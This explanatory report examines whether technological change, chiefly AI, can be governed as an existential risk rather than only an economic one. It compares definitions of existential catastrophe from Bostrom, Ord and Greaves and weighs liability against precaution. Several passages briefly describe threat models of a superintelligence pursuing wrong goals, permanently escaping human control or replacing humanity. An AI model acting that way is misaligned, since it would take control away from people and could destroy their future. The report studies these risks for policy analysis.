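# Whether technological change can be managed as an existential problem and not only an economic one

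## What it means to treat technological change as an existential problem

Technological change occurs when new tools and methods come into use and replace old ones. Governments have mostly managed it as an economic matter, asking how a new machine will affect output, wages and jobs, and writing rules about its side effects once some have appeared. Since around 2000, a number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a few technologies need different treatment because a failure with one of them could end humanity, or permanently destroy most of the value or potential of its future. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe. Commonly cited sources of existential risk include nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence (AI).

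Most of the argument is now about AI, and two terms recur in it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* defines it, is a self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain. President Trump uses the word for AI in general, which causes some confusion. The fear of extinction is about superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI safety, stressed to the news agency AFP, in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, that the fear is not about current systems.

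The question is pressing in late 2026 because the warnings now appear in documents with legal weight. On 26 October the AI company Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public sale of shares. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI without enough safeguards, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. DMNews reported in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) that investors bought $81.3 billion worth of the shares in November. Many people think the warnings are overblown. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites three large expert reviews as evidence that there is no consensus on extinction.

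### Three meanings of "existential"

People use "existential" to describe threats to humanity, threats to a particular group, and a loss of meaning in life. Much of the confusion in the public debate comes from switching between these meanings.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified dangers by scope and intensity. Their scope can be personal, local or global. People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least cope with it, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. By this strict definition, even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would count as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

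That addition refers to threats to a group. Bostrom's main example of a local terminal risk is genocide, and he gives permanent enslavement as another. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities under attack without ending humanity's prospects. In everyday speech, people use "existential" more broadly, for threats to a small country, a language with few speakers or a trade that machines are taking over. People in the group may see little difference between such a harm and the end of the world, but the difference is large for policy because people outside the group remain to help, prosecute and learn from what happened. Such harm is better called a "catastrophe for a group."

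A technology can also take away what people live for while leaving them alive and safe. The classic statement of this problem is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the economist John Maynard Keynes. His argument starts with compound growth. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He therefore predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by about 2030.

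Next he distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to stand above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, but absolute needs can be satisfied. So the "economic problem", by which Keynes meant the struggle for subsistence, could be solved or nearly solved within a hundred years if there were no important wars and no important growth in population. He concluded that it was not "the permanent problem of the human race".

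Keynes predicted "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary. He dreaded the effects of the abundance that would follow. Nature and habit had fitted people for striving, and abundance would deprive mankind of "its traditional purpose". He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", and noted that the rich of his own day, who already had leisure, had mostly used it badly. As a stopgap, he suggested spreading the remaining work thinly, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

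The forecast about hours failed. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. The essay that made the forecast has very little on who would receive the gains, which turned out to matter more than the burden of leisure.

This report sets the crisis of meaning aside because people would be alive to experience it, and because Keynes expected it to come gradually, "not as a catastrophe", with people slowly learning how to live well. The crisis is a real problem, and if it became universal and permanent it would come close to the loss of humanity's potential. But it does not by itself raise the distinctive difficulty of existential risk, which is that nobody gets to try again. From here on, "existential" refers only to humanity's existence or future.

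### The economic way of managing a technology

Under the economic approach, a government lets a technology spread, puts a price on its side effects, compensates the people who lose from it, and corrects mistakes as it discovers them. The reasoning is that most inventions do more good than harm, and that nobody can predict exactly what harm they will do.

The central concept is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a factory sells goods to its customers, for example, its neighbours breathe the smoke and receive no compensation. A tax on smoke or court-awarded damages to the neighbours makes the factory's owners bear this cost, which gives them a reason to reduce the smoke without requiring the state to know how to run the factory.

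For AI, much of the discussion of pricing is about lawsuits. *Product liability*, an editorial in DT Next, notes that litigation forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to sell safer products or restrict access to them. In ordinary cases, a victim has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger. Under strict liability, a harsher standard that lawmakers apply to activities such as running a nuclear power plant, the company pays even if it didn't know of the danger beforehand, just as a tiger's owner pays for a bite however carefully he guarded the animal. The editorial is open to this standard for AI, though it calls liability "an incomplete answer".

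The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI* argues for letting AI develop freely. Its main evidence on jobs is a survey of 6,000 chief executives in four countries, who expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.7 per cent over three years, and an analysis of more than 12,000 European firms, in which AI raised productivity with little measurable effect on employment. These findings are useful for planning retraining and welfare policy over the next few years. But they concern tools that firms have now or expect soon, so they have no bearing on whether a much more capable system could escape human control.

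The great strength of this approach is feedback. Car crashes are frequent, visible and survivable for society as a whole, so engineers and legislators have had a century of data to help them make cars safer. Caution also carries safety risks, since a rule that blocks a new device keeps the older and perhaps more dangerous one in use.

### The existential way

All of that depends on there being a next time. Bostrom argued that for existential risks the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn, is "unworkable". That leaves prevention, which requires foresight about threats that have never occurred and a willingness to act decisively against them and bear the moral and economic costs. He doubted that existing institutions would help much, because people built them in response to disasters that had happened many times, such as epidemics, earthquakes and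 wars.

Protection from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who contributed nothing, so markets tend to provide too little of it and each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Extinction itself is an externality for which no court could award damages, because no one would be left to sue or be sued.

Treating technological change as an existential problem also takes coordination. If ten laboratories can build a dangerous system and nine refrain, the tenth can still build it. Anthropic used this reasoning in 2026 when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. According to Prothom Alo, the company argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it stopped alone. That may be an honest account of the incentives or a convenient excuse, but either way, restraint by one company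 achieves little.

The last element is forgone growth, meaning the medicines and income that arrive later or never when technology advances more slowly. There may also be political harms. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* raises the worry that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and realize how much they gave up only after the fear has passed.

Steve Fuller, a sociologist writing for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), rejects the premise. He holds that humans are too weak to build a weapon that kills everyone but strong enough to recover from their errors. If he is right, people can always try again after a technology goes wrong, and it is enough to manage technological change as an economic problem. But past recoveries are weak evidence for such a general claim, because nobody would be left to record an exception. *p(Doom)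 Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, makes a more modest objection that seems to me harder to dismiss. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than alarmed people admit, and that the measures needed to address them are usually less sweeping and more readily available.

### One technology under both

Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI models builds a better one. An example would be a frontier model that could do most of the work of designing its own successor.

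Officials who manage the release economically will calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is sure to add 1 trillion dollars to world output and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 20 trillion dollars of damage by disabling banks and power grids. The expected damage is 200 billion dollars, and the expected net gain is 800 billion. The officials allow the release and make the developer bear the 200 billion through a tax, compulsory insurance or the threat of lawsuits. They spend some of the gain on workers who lose their jobs. If the grids do fail, engineers find out why and fix the problem in the next model.

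Liability becomes less effective at harms well short of extinction, because a developer cannot pay out more than it has. Anthropic's expected value was a little over 1 trillion dollars when it filed for its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so a 20-trillion-dollar judgment would bankrupt the company and leave most of the damages unpaid.

Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected loss for a 1 in 100 chance of permanently losing human control, just as it does for a 1 in 100 chance of a grid failure. But after a permanent loss of control, nobody could collect compensation and no later model could contain the fix. The expected loss also depends on how much one values humanity's future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom's estimates of the lives at stake range from 10¹⁶, for people on Earth alone, to 10⁵², if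 minds can run on computers. Nobody can estimate the probability from past frequencies either. Bostrom replies that a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if it later proves empty. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how likely the lion is, and without some estimate the same reasoning would forbid almost any new technology.

Officials who manage the model as an existential problem therefore make their decisions before it exists. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* summarizes both positions. The Washington Post's editorial board held that AI models are products and that "ruinous damages" will keep their makers careful. Ezra Klein of The New York Times answered that punishment will not help if AI runs amok, and proposed a ban on letting AI models write their own code. Officials would also need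 to have emergency powers ready in advance. Companies in California must report an AI catastrophe within fifteen days, but The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) calls instead for standing legal authority to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. The officials will have given up their trillion dollars for very little unless rival laboratories, including those in China, accept the same limits.

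The economic and existential approaches overlap. An economist can include extinction in a cost-benefit analysis, and someone who fears extinction can support strict liability. Outside audits, secure test environments and compulsory incident reporting, most of which The Korea Times recommends as ordinary prudence, would also lower the risk of losing control. Supporters of the two approaches disagree on a narrower question, which is whether to hold back a technology that passes the usual cost-benefit test because it might cause a kind of disaster that nobody has ever observed.

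### Whether it can be managed

Whether technological change can be managed as an existential problem depends on whether that category is well defined, how much priority such problems deserve, and whether institutions can manage them. Someone can think that extinction by AI is a well-defined danger that outranks most others and still believe that no existing government can do much about it.

If officials cannot agree on which dangers count as existential, ministers will stretch special powers to cover anything they dislike. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes the opposite complaint, that Bostrom set the threshold needlessly high and so demoted disasters that would cause mass suffering. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* distinguishes "crisis risks", which may kill people, from the end of civilization, and classes AI's dangers as crisis risks.

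Classing technological change as an existential problem may not justify different priorities, because a well-defined danger can still be too improbable to deserve much money. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people than of AI killing everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Whether different priorities are justified therefore depends partly on how much weight a government should give these estimates.

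Incentives are the main obstacle to institutions acting on an existential problem. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* gives the standard objection that a pause will not last while the United States and China each fear falling behind. Companies are in a similar position. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

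## Definitions of an existential catastrophe

Philosophers have revised the definition of an existential catastrophe for more than twenty years, usually because somebody thought of a case that didn't fit the existing wording. These cases include world dictatorships that nobody can overthrow and machines that think but feel nothing. Although many of the cases are strange, they matter for policy because a government trying to prevent existential catastrophes has to know whether they count.

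### Bostrom's wording and Ord's

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into "posthumanity", his term for a technologically enhanced successor to the present species. In a shriek, some kind of posthumanity develops but achieves very little of what was possible and desirable, for instance because a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues the wrong goals. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

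By 2013 Bostrom had added the words "premature" and "desirable" to his definition, which now covered the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. He also replaced his four colourful names for the types of catastrophe. Human extinction remained a category. The others were permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity; flawed realization, in which it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity in good order but later loses everything.

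One of Bostrom's examples of permanent stagnation is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. Such a regime would count as an existential catastrophe even if people lived comfortably under it. Because a mature civilization could build superintelligent minds, a worldwide ban on advanced AI might also qualify if no later generation could repeal it, but a pause that people could end when they chose would not.

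In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction without naming it, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, Ord left the threshold vague but required that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The group worried that readers would take "destruction" to mean total destruction, so it preferred to specify "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

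The group also complained that writers confuse existential risk with existential catastrophe. It cited a paper on pandemics whose model gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Every pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small, so the figure is presumably the chance of extinction itself. Confusing the two changes the probability by a large and unknown factor.

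Bostrom did not say exactly what he meant by "potential", and Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines it. Much of the later work has been an attempt to define the word or do without it.

### Extinction

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction, without referring to humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two faults with it. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, and extinction after people have lasted as long as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Second, the species is the wrong thing to track, because if humans slowly evolved until biologists classed their descendants as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would have disappeared without anything bad having happened.

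She therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, where "sentient" means able to feel. She uses "Earth-originating" instead of "on Earth" because people might abandon the planet and live equally well elsewhere. The term also means that a distant alien civilization could not make up for the loss of everyone here.

Grilo (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a commentary on Greaves's paper of the same title, pointed out that many cases of human extinction would not count as existential catastrophes under this wording. If everyone died, another intelligent and sentient species might evolve, in which case such life would not have ended permanently on Earth. Grilo estimated the chance that no such species would evolve after a repeat of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. He assumed that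 a new species would take 132 million years to appear on average, twice the time since that impact, and that it would have a billion years to do so. The chance of none appearing is then about 0.05 per cent.

The calculation extrapolates from one planet, where intelligence had to appear for anyone to make the calculation. For this reason, Bostrom warned in 2002 against drawing comfort from Earth's history. He added in 2013 that a successor species might lack the qualities that people have reason to value. Grilo himself makes an exception for malevolent AI, which would still exist after killing everyone and would probably keep control of the future. His objection therefore weakens the case for calling an asteroid impact existential much more than the case for calling AI existential.

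Greaves gave up on extinction as the test because it excludes other outcomes that could be nearly as bad. Humanity could survive a nuclear war or a pandemic in small numbers, at subsistence level, and never rebuild an advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology could take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely.

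Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use a hypothetical case to argue that extinction is not the only kind of existential catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and everybody dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though most of the damage was done thousands of years earlier, when the regime became impossible to remove.

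### Value lost in hindsight

To include such cases, Greaves takes extinction as a benchmark and asks which other events are about as bad. An existential catastrophe could then be any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. People who doubt that extinction would be very bad would need another benchmark.

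Whether an event meets this test depends on what happens afterwards, so nobody can be sure at the time. Citizens of a new world dictatorship might call it an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if it collapsed after thirty years. This makes the test harder to apply but still useful, since people can act to reduce the probability of an event that they could only classify later.

The odder problem is that trivial acts can count as existential catastrophes. Suppose that someone helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes whom the stranger meets, which changes who is born, and a century later one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship. Helping the stranger brought about the loss of most of the future's value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange". It gives no reason to stop helping people across roads, because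 refusing to help is just as likely to lead to disaster by some other route.

Other disasters can be defined by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami. This cannot fix the problem for existential catastrophes, because nearly all of their harm lies in the centuries that follow. A definition could instead require the event to lead to the loss in a reasonably predictable way. But once predictability matters, it is simpler to judge an event by what people could reasonably expect from it, as Greaves goes on to do.

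### Value lost in expectation

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world. They arrived at this definition by considering a dictatorship from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It is unclear whether such a regime counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss to be permanent. Excluding it would leave out the kind of thing people should strive to prevent, but including it would mean that a supposedly permanent loss turned out to be temporary if humanity later escaped. Using expected value avoids this problem because it can fall a long way without reaching zero.

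Greaves makes the definition exact with an inequality. Let E(now) be the expected value of the future on present evidence. Let E(C) be its expected value on the supposition that some event C happens, and E(X) its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))

The expected loss from the event must exceed a fraction α of the expected loss from immediate extinction. Both losses are differences in expected value, so it doesn't matter where the scale of value has its zero. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She considers this vagueness desirable because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way.

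Suppose, for illustration, that the future now has an expected value of 100 and that extinction would reduce it to 0. A terrible war from which humanity recovers would reduce it to 97. A world dictatorship is harder to score because it might not be permanent. If it has a 60 per cent chance of being permanent, which would make the future worth 5, and a 40 per cent chance of falling, which would make it worth 90, the expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 90 = 39.

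| Event | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Existential if α is 50%? | Existential if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War with recovery | 97 | 3% | No | No |
| Dictatorship, 60% chance of permanence | 39 | 61% | Yes | No |
| Dictatorship, certain to be permanent | 5 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

The war might kill hundreds of millions of people and still fall far short of both thresholds, whatever value of α in Greaves's range is used. The concept's critics find this feature the hardest to accept.

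The dictatorship is more sensitive. At a threshold of 50 per cent, it is existential if its chance of being permanent is above about 47 per cent. At a threshold of 90 per cent, that chance has to be above about 94 per cent. Two officials who agree on every value in the example can therefore disagree about whether the takeover is existential. An official who puts the chance of permanence at 40 per cent gets an expected value of 56, a loss of 44 per cent, and would not call the takeover existential even at the lower threshold.

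Any cutoff also treats a loss of 51 points very differently from a loss of 49, though the two are almost equally bad. The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that the field's terminology has turned rough heuristics into fixed assumptions and drawn people away from calculating expected values. The example above partly supports this criticism, since someone who already has the figure of 39 learns nothing more from being told whether the dictatorship is "existential". The label is useful mainly to people who cannot do the calculation, and nearly everyone is in that position with AI.

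Expected value can also fall twice. If the dictatorship takes power, expected value drops from 100 to 39. If its last opponents later lose any chance of removing it, expected value drops again, to 5. This second drop removes about 87 per cent of the remaining value, so it is another existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this result. They also define an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value enormously. Overthrowing the dictatorship would be one, since it would raise expected value from 39 to 90. They give the origin of life as a past example.

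### The secret lock-in

The inequality depends on what it means to suppose that an event happens. Greaves needs a meaning that works even if nobody notices the event. The natural reading, that observers become more pessimistic after the event, fails for extinction because no observers would remain. It can also fail for a permanent dictatorship, since people outside it may have no reason to think it is permanent.

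One candidate is conditioning, the standard way of updating probabilities on learning that an event has occurred. Greaves tests it with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim, and a resistance movement forms. Most people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this until the public finds out.

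If expected value is conditioned on what people know, discovering that a dictatorship is permanent can count as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Suppose that before the discovery people put the chance of lock-in at 10 per cent, and keep the values of 5 for a permanent dictatorship and 90 for one that falls. The expected value of the future is then 81.5. When people learn that the regime is permanent, the expected value drops to 5, a loss of about 94 per cent, which passes the test at either threshold. This conflicts with the intuition that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery is only terrible news about it.

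Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which evaluates an event by what would happen if it occurred, holding fixed everything the event would not cause. Someone who sees a barometer's needle drop should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger would not cause one. Similarly, discovering evidence of lock-in does not cause lock-in, so imaging on the discovery leaves the chance of lock-in at 10 per cent and the expected value at 81.5. In most of the scenarios this covers, people have found misleading evidence about a regime that will actually fall. Since the discovery does not reduce the expected value, the takeover is still the catastrophe.

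This makes little practical difference, as Greaves admits. Even if the discovery counted as a catastrophe, nobody could usefully prevent it, because any step that made people less likely to learn that the regime was permanent would also make them less likely to learn that it was weak. Still, imaging gives the better definition, because people who want to prevent existential catastrophes want to change the world, not merely avoid bad news about it.

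Another solution is to use objective chances instead of evidence. The chance that the dictatorship would last was already close to 1 when it took power, whatever anyone believed, and the discovery didn't raise it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also had objective probabilities in mind. But it is hard to say which chances these are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event could change that. So the chances have to come from a less detailed description of the world, such as one in which a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. President Kennedy was using this kind of description when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". There are many such descriptions, from chemistry to political science, and it is unclear which one the definition should use.

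For that reason Greaves leans towards evidential probability, the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim. One difficulty is that if a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover. Supposing that it happened then doesn't lower expectations for the future, so it wouldn't count as a catastrophe. Greaves replies that it was a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had just before it. Bostrom also ties risk to evidence. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could yet rule it out, so he counts the test as the first man-made existential risk.

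The choice between evidence and objective chance matters more for AI than in the dictatorship story. A laboratory that has tested a frontier model in private has evidence that a regulator lacks. On the evidential view, the same release could correctly count as an existential catastrophe given the laboratory's evidence and as an ordinary product launch given the regulator's. The regulator therefore has good reason to ask for the test results before classifying the release.

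### What "potential" could mean

Most of the literature still follows Bostrom and Ord in defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Greaves considers three things this could mean. One is that potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, potential would never fall, because hardly anything is strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom.

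In her more realistic counterexample, a dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance of revolt. The best possible future is as good as before, or nearly so, yet it would be absurd to conclude from that small chance that no catastrophe had occurred. The same flaw appears in the worked example, where the dictatorship leaves open a future worth 90. It therefore destroys only 10 per cent of potential, measured by the best possible future, but 61 per cent of expected value.

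Potential might instead mean how well things would go, in expectation, if humanity took the best possible course from now on. Greaves rejects this definition because many of the worst scenarios are bad because people will not take that course. A world whose people could overthrow their rulers by coordinating perfectly, but never will, has lost nearly everything that matters. The remaining option is to define potential as expected value, but then the word adds nothing, and Greaves would leave it out of the official definition.

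Greaves's preferred definition keeps the test of a large loss in humanity's expected value and adds that the loss must be permanent. "Humanity" means Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The permanence requirement excludes a case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in constant torment, and the world returns to normal after 2200. Their suffering could cancel out as much value as extinction would. Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic, but she wants the definition to focus on the dangers people actually worry about, in which things stay worse for as long as humanity might have lasted.

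### The case for a narrower word

These refinements to the definition have had little effect on how people talk about AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that both critics and believers use terms loosely. Joy Buolamwini, who objects to the focus on existential risk, discusses lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without distinguishing them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who takes the danger seriously, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Joseph Carlsmith's well-known report on power-seeking AI doesn't define existential risk, though it focuses on AI disempowering humanity in ways that end in extinction.

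Some writers propose using "existential risk" primarily to mean the risk of human extinction, since the debate about AI is mostly about extinction. They recognize that philosophers use the term more broadly.

There are good reasons to define an existential catastrophe as human extinction. Extinction is a matter of fact, so people with very different moral views can agree on whether it has happened. Newspaper readers who see the word "existential" will probably think of extinction anyway. The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's share prospectus does not by itself make clear to investors whether it means extinction or something that people would survive.

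Using "existential" to mean only extinction is redundant, because English already has a clear word for that. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended in 2015 that people say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, and Convergence Analysis repeated the advice. Following it would clear up the confusion that Swoboda and colleagues describe and leave "existential" free for the wider category. Without that wider meaning, there would be no common term that also covers a permanent dictatorship, which many people fear from AI almost as much as extinction. Writers who use "existential" in the wider sense should say which outcome they mean.

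Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies, divides the field into successive "waves" that differ partly in how they define the key terms.

### If AI replaced humanity

The definitions differ most about a future in which AI systems replace humanity. In a gentle version of this future, the last humans live out comfortable lives, have no children, and leave the world to machines.

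If an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, then machines replacing humans would be one, whatever the machines are like. Swoboda and colleagues would probably agree, since they describe the risk as one to "our continued survival as a species." Bostrom reaches a different result because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include intelligent machines built on Earth. He sees no reason to suppose that the biological category matches what people value, and even suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe.

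His view changes if the machines have no conscious experience. Their civilization might be rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. Bostrom classifies this as flawed realization because intelligent life has not ended. Ord gives a similar example, in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realizing how much less valuable the machines are. For Greaves, the replacement would be a premature extinction in her broader sense, because unconscious machines would not continue sentient life. She adds that unconscious AI might go on to create many other beings with good lives, in which case the future could still be very valuable.

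The expected-value definition requires numerical values and probabilities. Suppose someone values a future of conscious machines at 100, the same as the human future it replaces, and a future of unconscious machines at 0. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the machines are conscious, the expected value falls to 30. This 70 per cent loss is existential if the threshold is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90. Someone who values only human lives would score both machine futures at 0 and call the replacement existential at any threshold. These two people would disagree at the 90 per cent threshold even if they shared every scientific belief about the machines.

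The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, takes a position between these. He sees humanity's future as a shared project whose worth depends partly on continuity with the past. On this view, a future of happy machines with no interest in human science, art or family life could still be a very large loss.

### Facts and values in the definitions

Bostrom says his concept is partly evaluative. Human extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive categories, because they depend only on whether intelligent life survives and how far its technology develops, but identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires judging whether the outcome is good. He doesn't define even extinction as bad, because one existential catastrophe could in theory be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

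An example in Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how much the definition depends on which future is considered desirable. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then a smooth transition to a posthuman world after an eighty-year delay would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would have died before then, unless medicine learned to extend life or preserve the dead. Someone who gives future people equal weight would regard the same delay as trivial. People who want to speed up AI to cure ageing and people who want to slow it down for safety could therefore each use the same definition to accuse the other side of risking an existential catastrophe.

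Some of the evaluative judgements are still easy. Bostrom gives the example of a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, with great technological powers that it never uses. Hardly anyone would call that a good use of humanity's prospects. Where people are unsure, he argues that they can treat moral uncertainty much as they treat factual uncertainty. If it is reasonable to think that an outcome might be existentially bad, that is a reason to avoid it, even if it would in fact have been harmless. This reasoning favours caution about the gentle replacement by AI while nobody knows whether the machines are conscious or how much that matters.

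Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both seen some advantage in a purely descriptive definition, partly because scientists often avoid openly moral language. She is unconvinced because the only such definition available is extinction, which leaves too much out. She proposes using moral argument to identify the outcomes that would be bad enough, then having scientists study each of them in neutral terms. For example, a political scientist needs no theory of value to study the factual question of whether surveillance could make a government impossible to overthrow.

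A ministry could likewise name human extinction and irreversible dictatorship as outcomes to prevent. It would not need a position on machine consciousness or the worth of lives a million years from now unless someone asked for permission to build humanity's successors.

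## Threats to humanity and threats to particular groups

By the definitions that Bostrom, Ord and Greaves use, recorded history almost certainly contains no existential catastrophe. Genocides, plagues and world wars do not qualify, because humanity kept most of its future. Some critics take this as proof that the definitions measure the wrong thing. Judging that criticism requires knowing how a threat to humanity differs from a threat to a particular group, and whether the difference matters morally or is only a way of classifying disasters.

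### Bostrom's grid

In 2013 Bostrom replaced his earlier six-box classification with a finer grid that sorts risks by severity and scope. A harm's severity can be imperceptible (barely noticeable), endurable (significant damage that does not completely ruin quality of life) or crushing (death or a drastic, permanent reduction in quality of life). Its scope can be personal, local (a region or a distinct group), global, trans-generational (humanity for many generations) or pan-generational (all or nearly all future generations). Existential risks are those that are at least crushing in severity and at least pan-generational in scope.

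Bostrom put genocide and extinction on the grid himself. The other placements below apply his definitions to new cases.

| Event | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of an occupation | Local | Endurable for most of its workers |
| Loss of a low-lying island state | Local | Endurable for islanders who can resettle, crushing for those who cannot |
| Genocide | Local | Crushing |
| Pandemic with recovery | Global | Crushing for those who die, endurable for most others |
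| Extinction | Pan-generational | Crushing |

Genocide and extinction have the same severity in the grid, so the grid doesn't imply that a victim of genocide suffers less than a victim of extinction. The two events differ in how many people they affect and in whether anyone is born afterwards.

The island state fits the grid less well. Tuvalu, in the Pacific, has roughly 10,000 people living on atolls a few metres above the sea. If the sea made the atolls uninhabitable but every citizen found a decent home and income abroad, the loss would count as endurable, because the grid measures severity by the quality of people's lives. Yet a country would have disappeared, and its language might follow within a few generations. The scope axis combines the number of people affected with the length of time, but it always measures time by the generations of humanity as a whole. The grid therefore has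 no row for a small group that loses something forever, as Tuvaluans would lose their homeland.

An occupation is easier to classify than a people. Its workers may suffer badly when machines take over, but they can move to other work, and their children lose little by never entering the trade, whereas the children of a people that loses its homeland cannot replace it in the same way.

### Parfit's comparison

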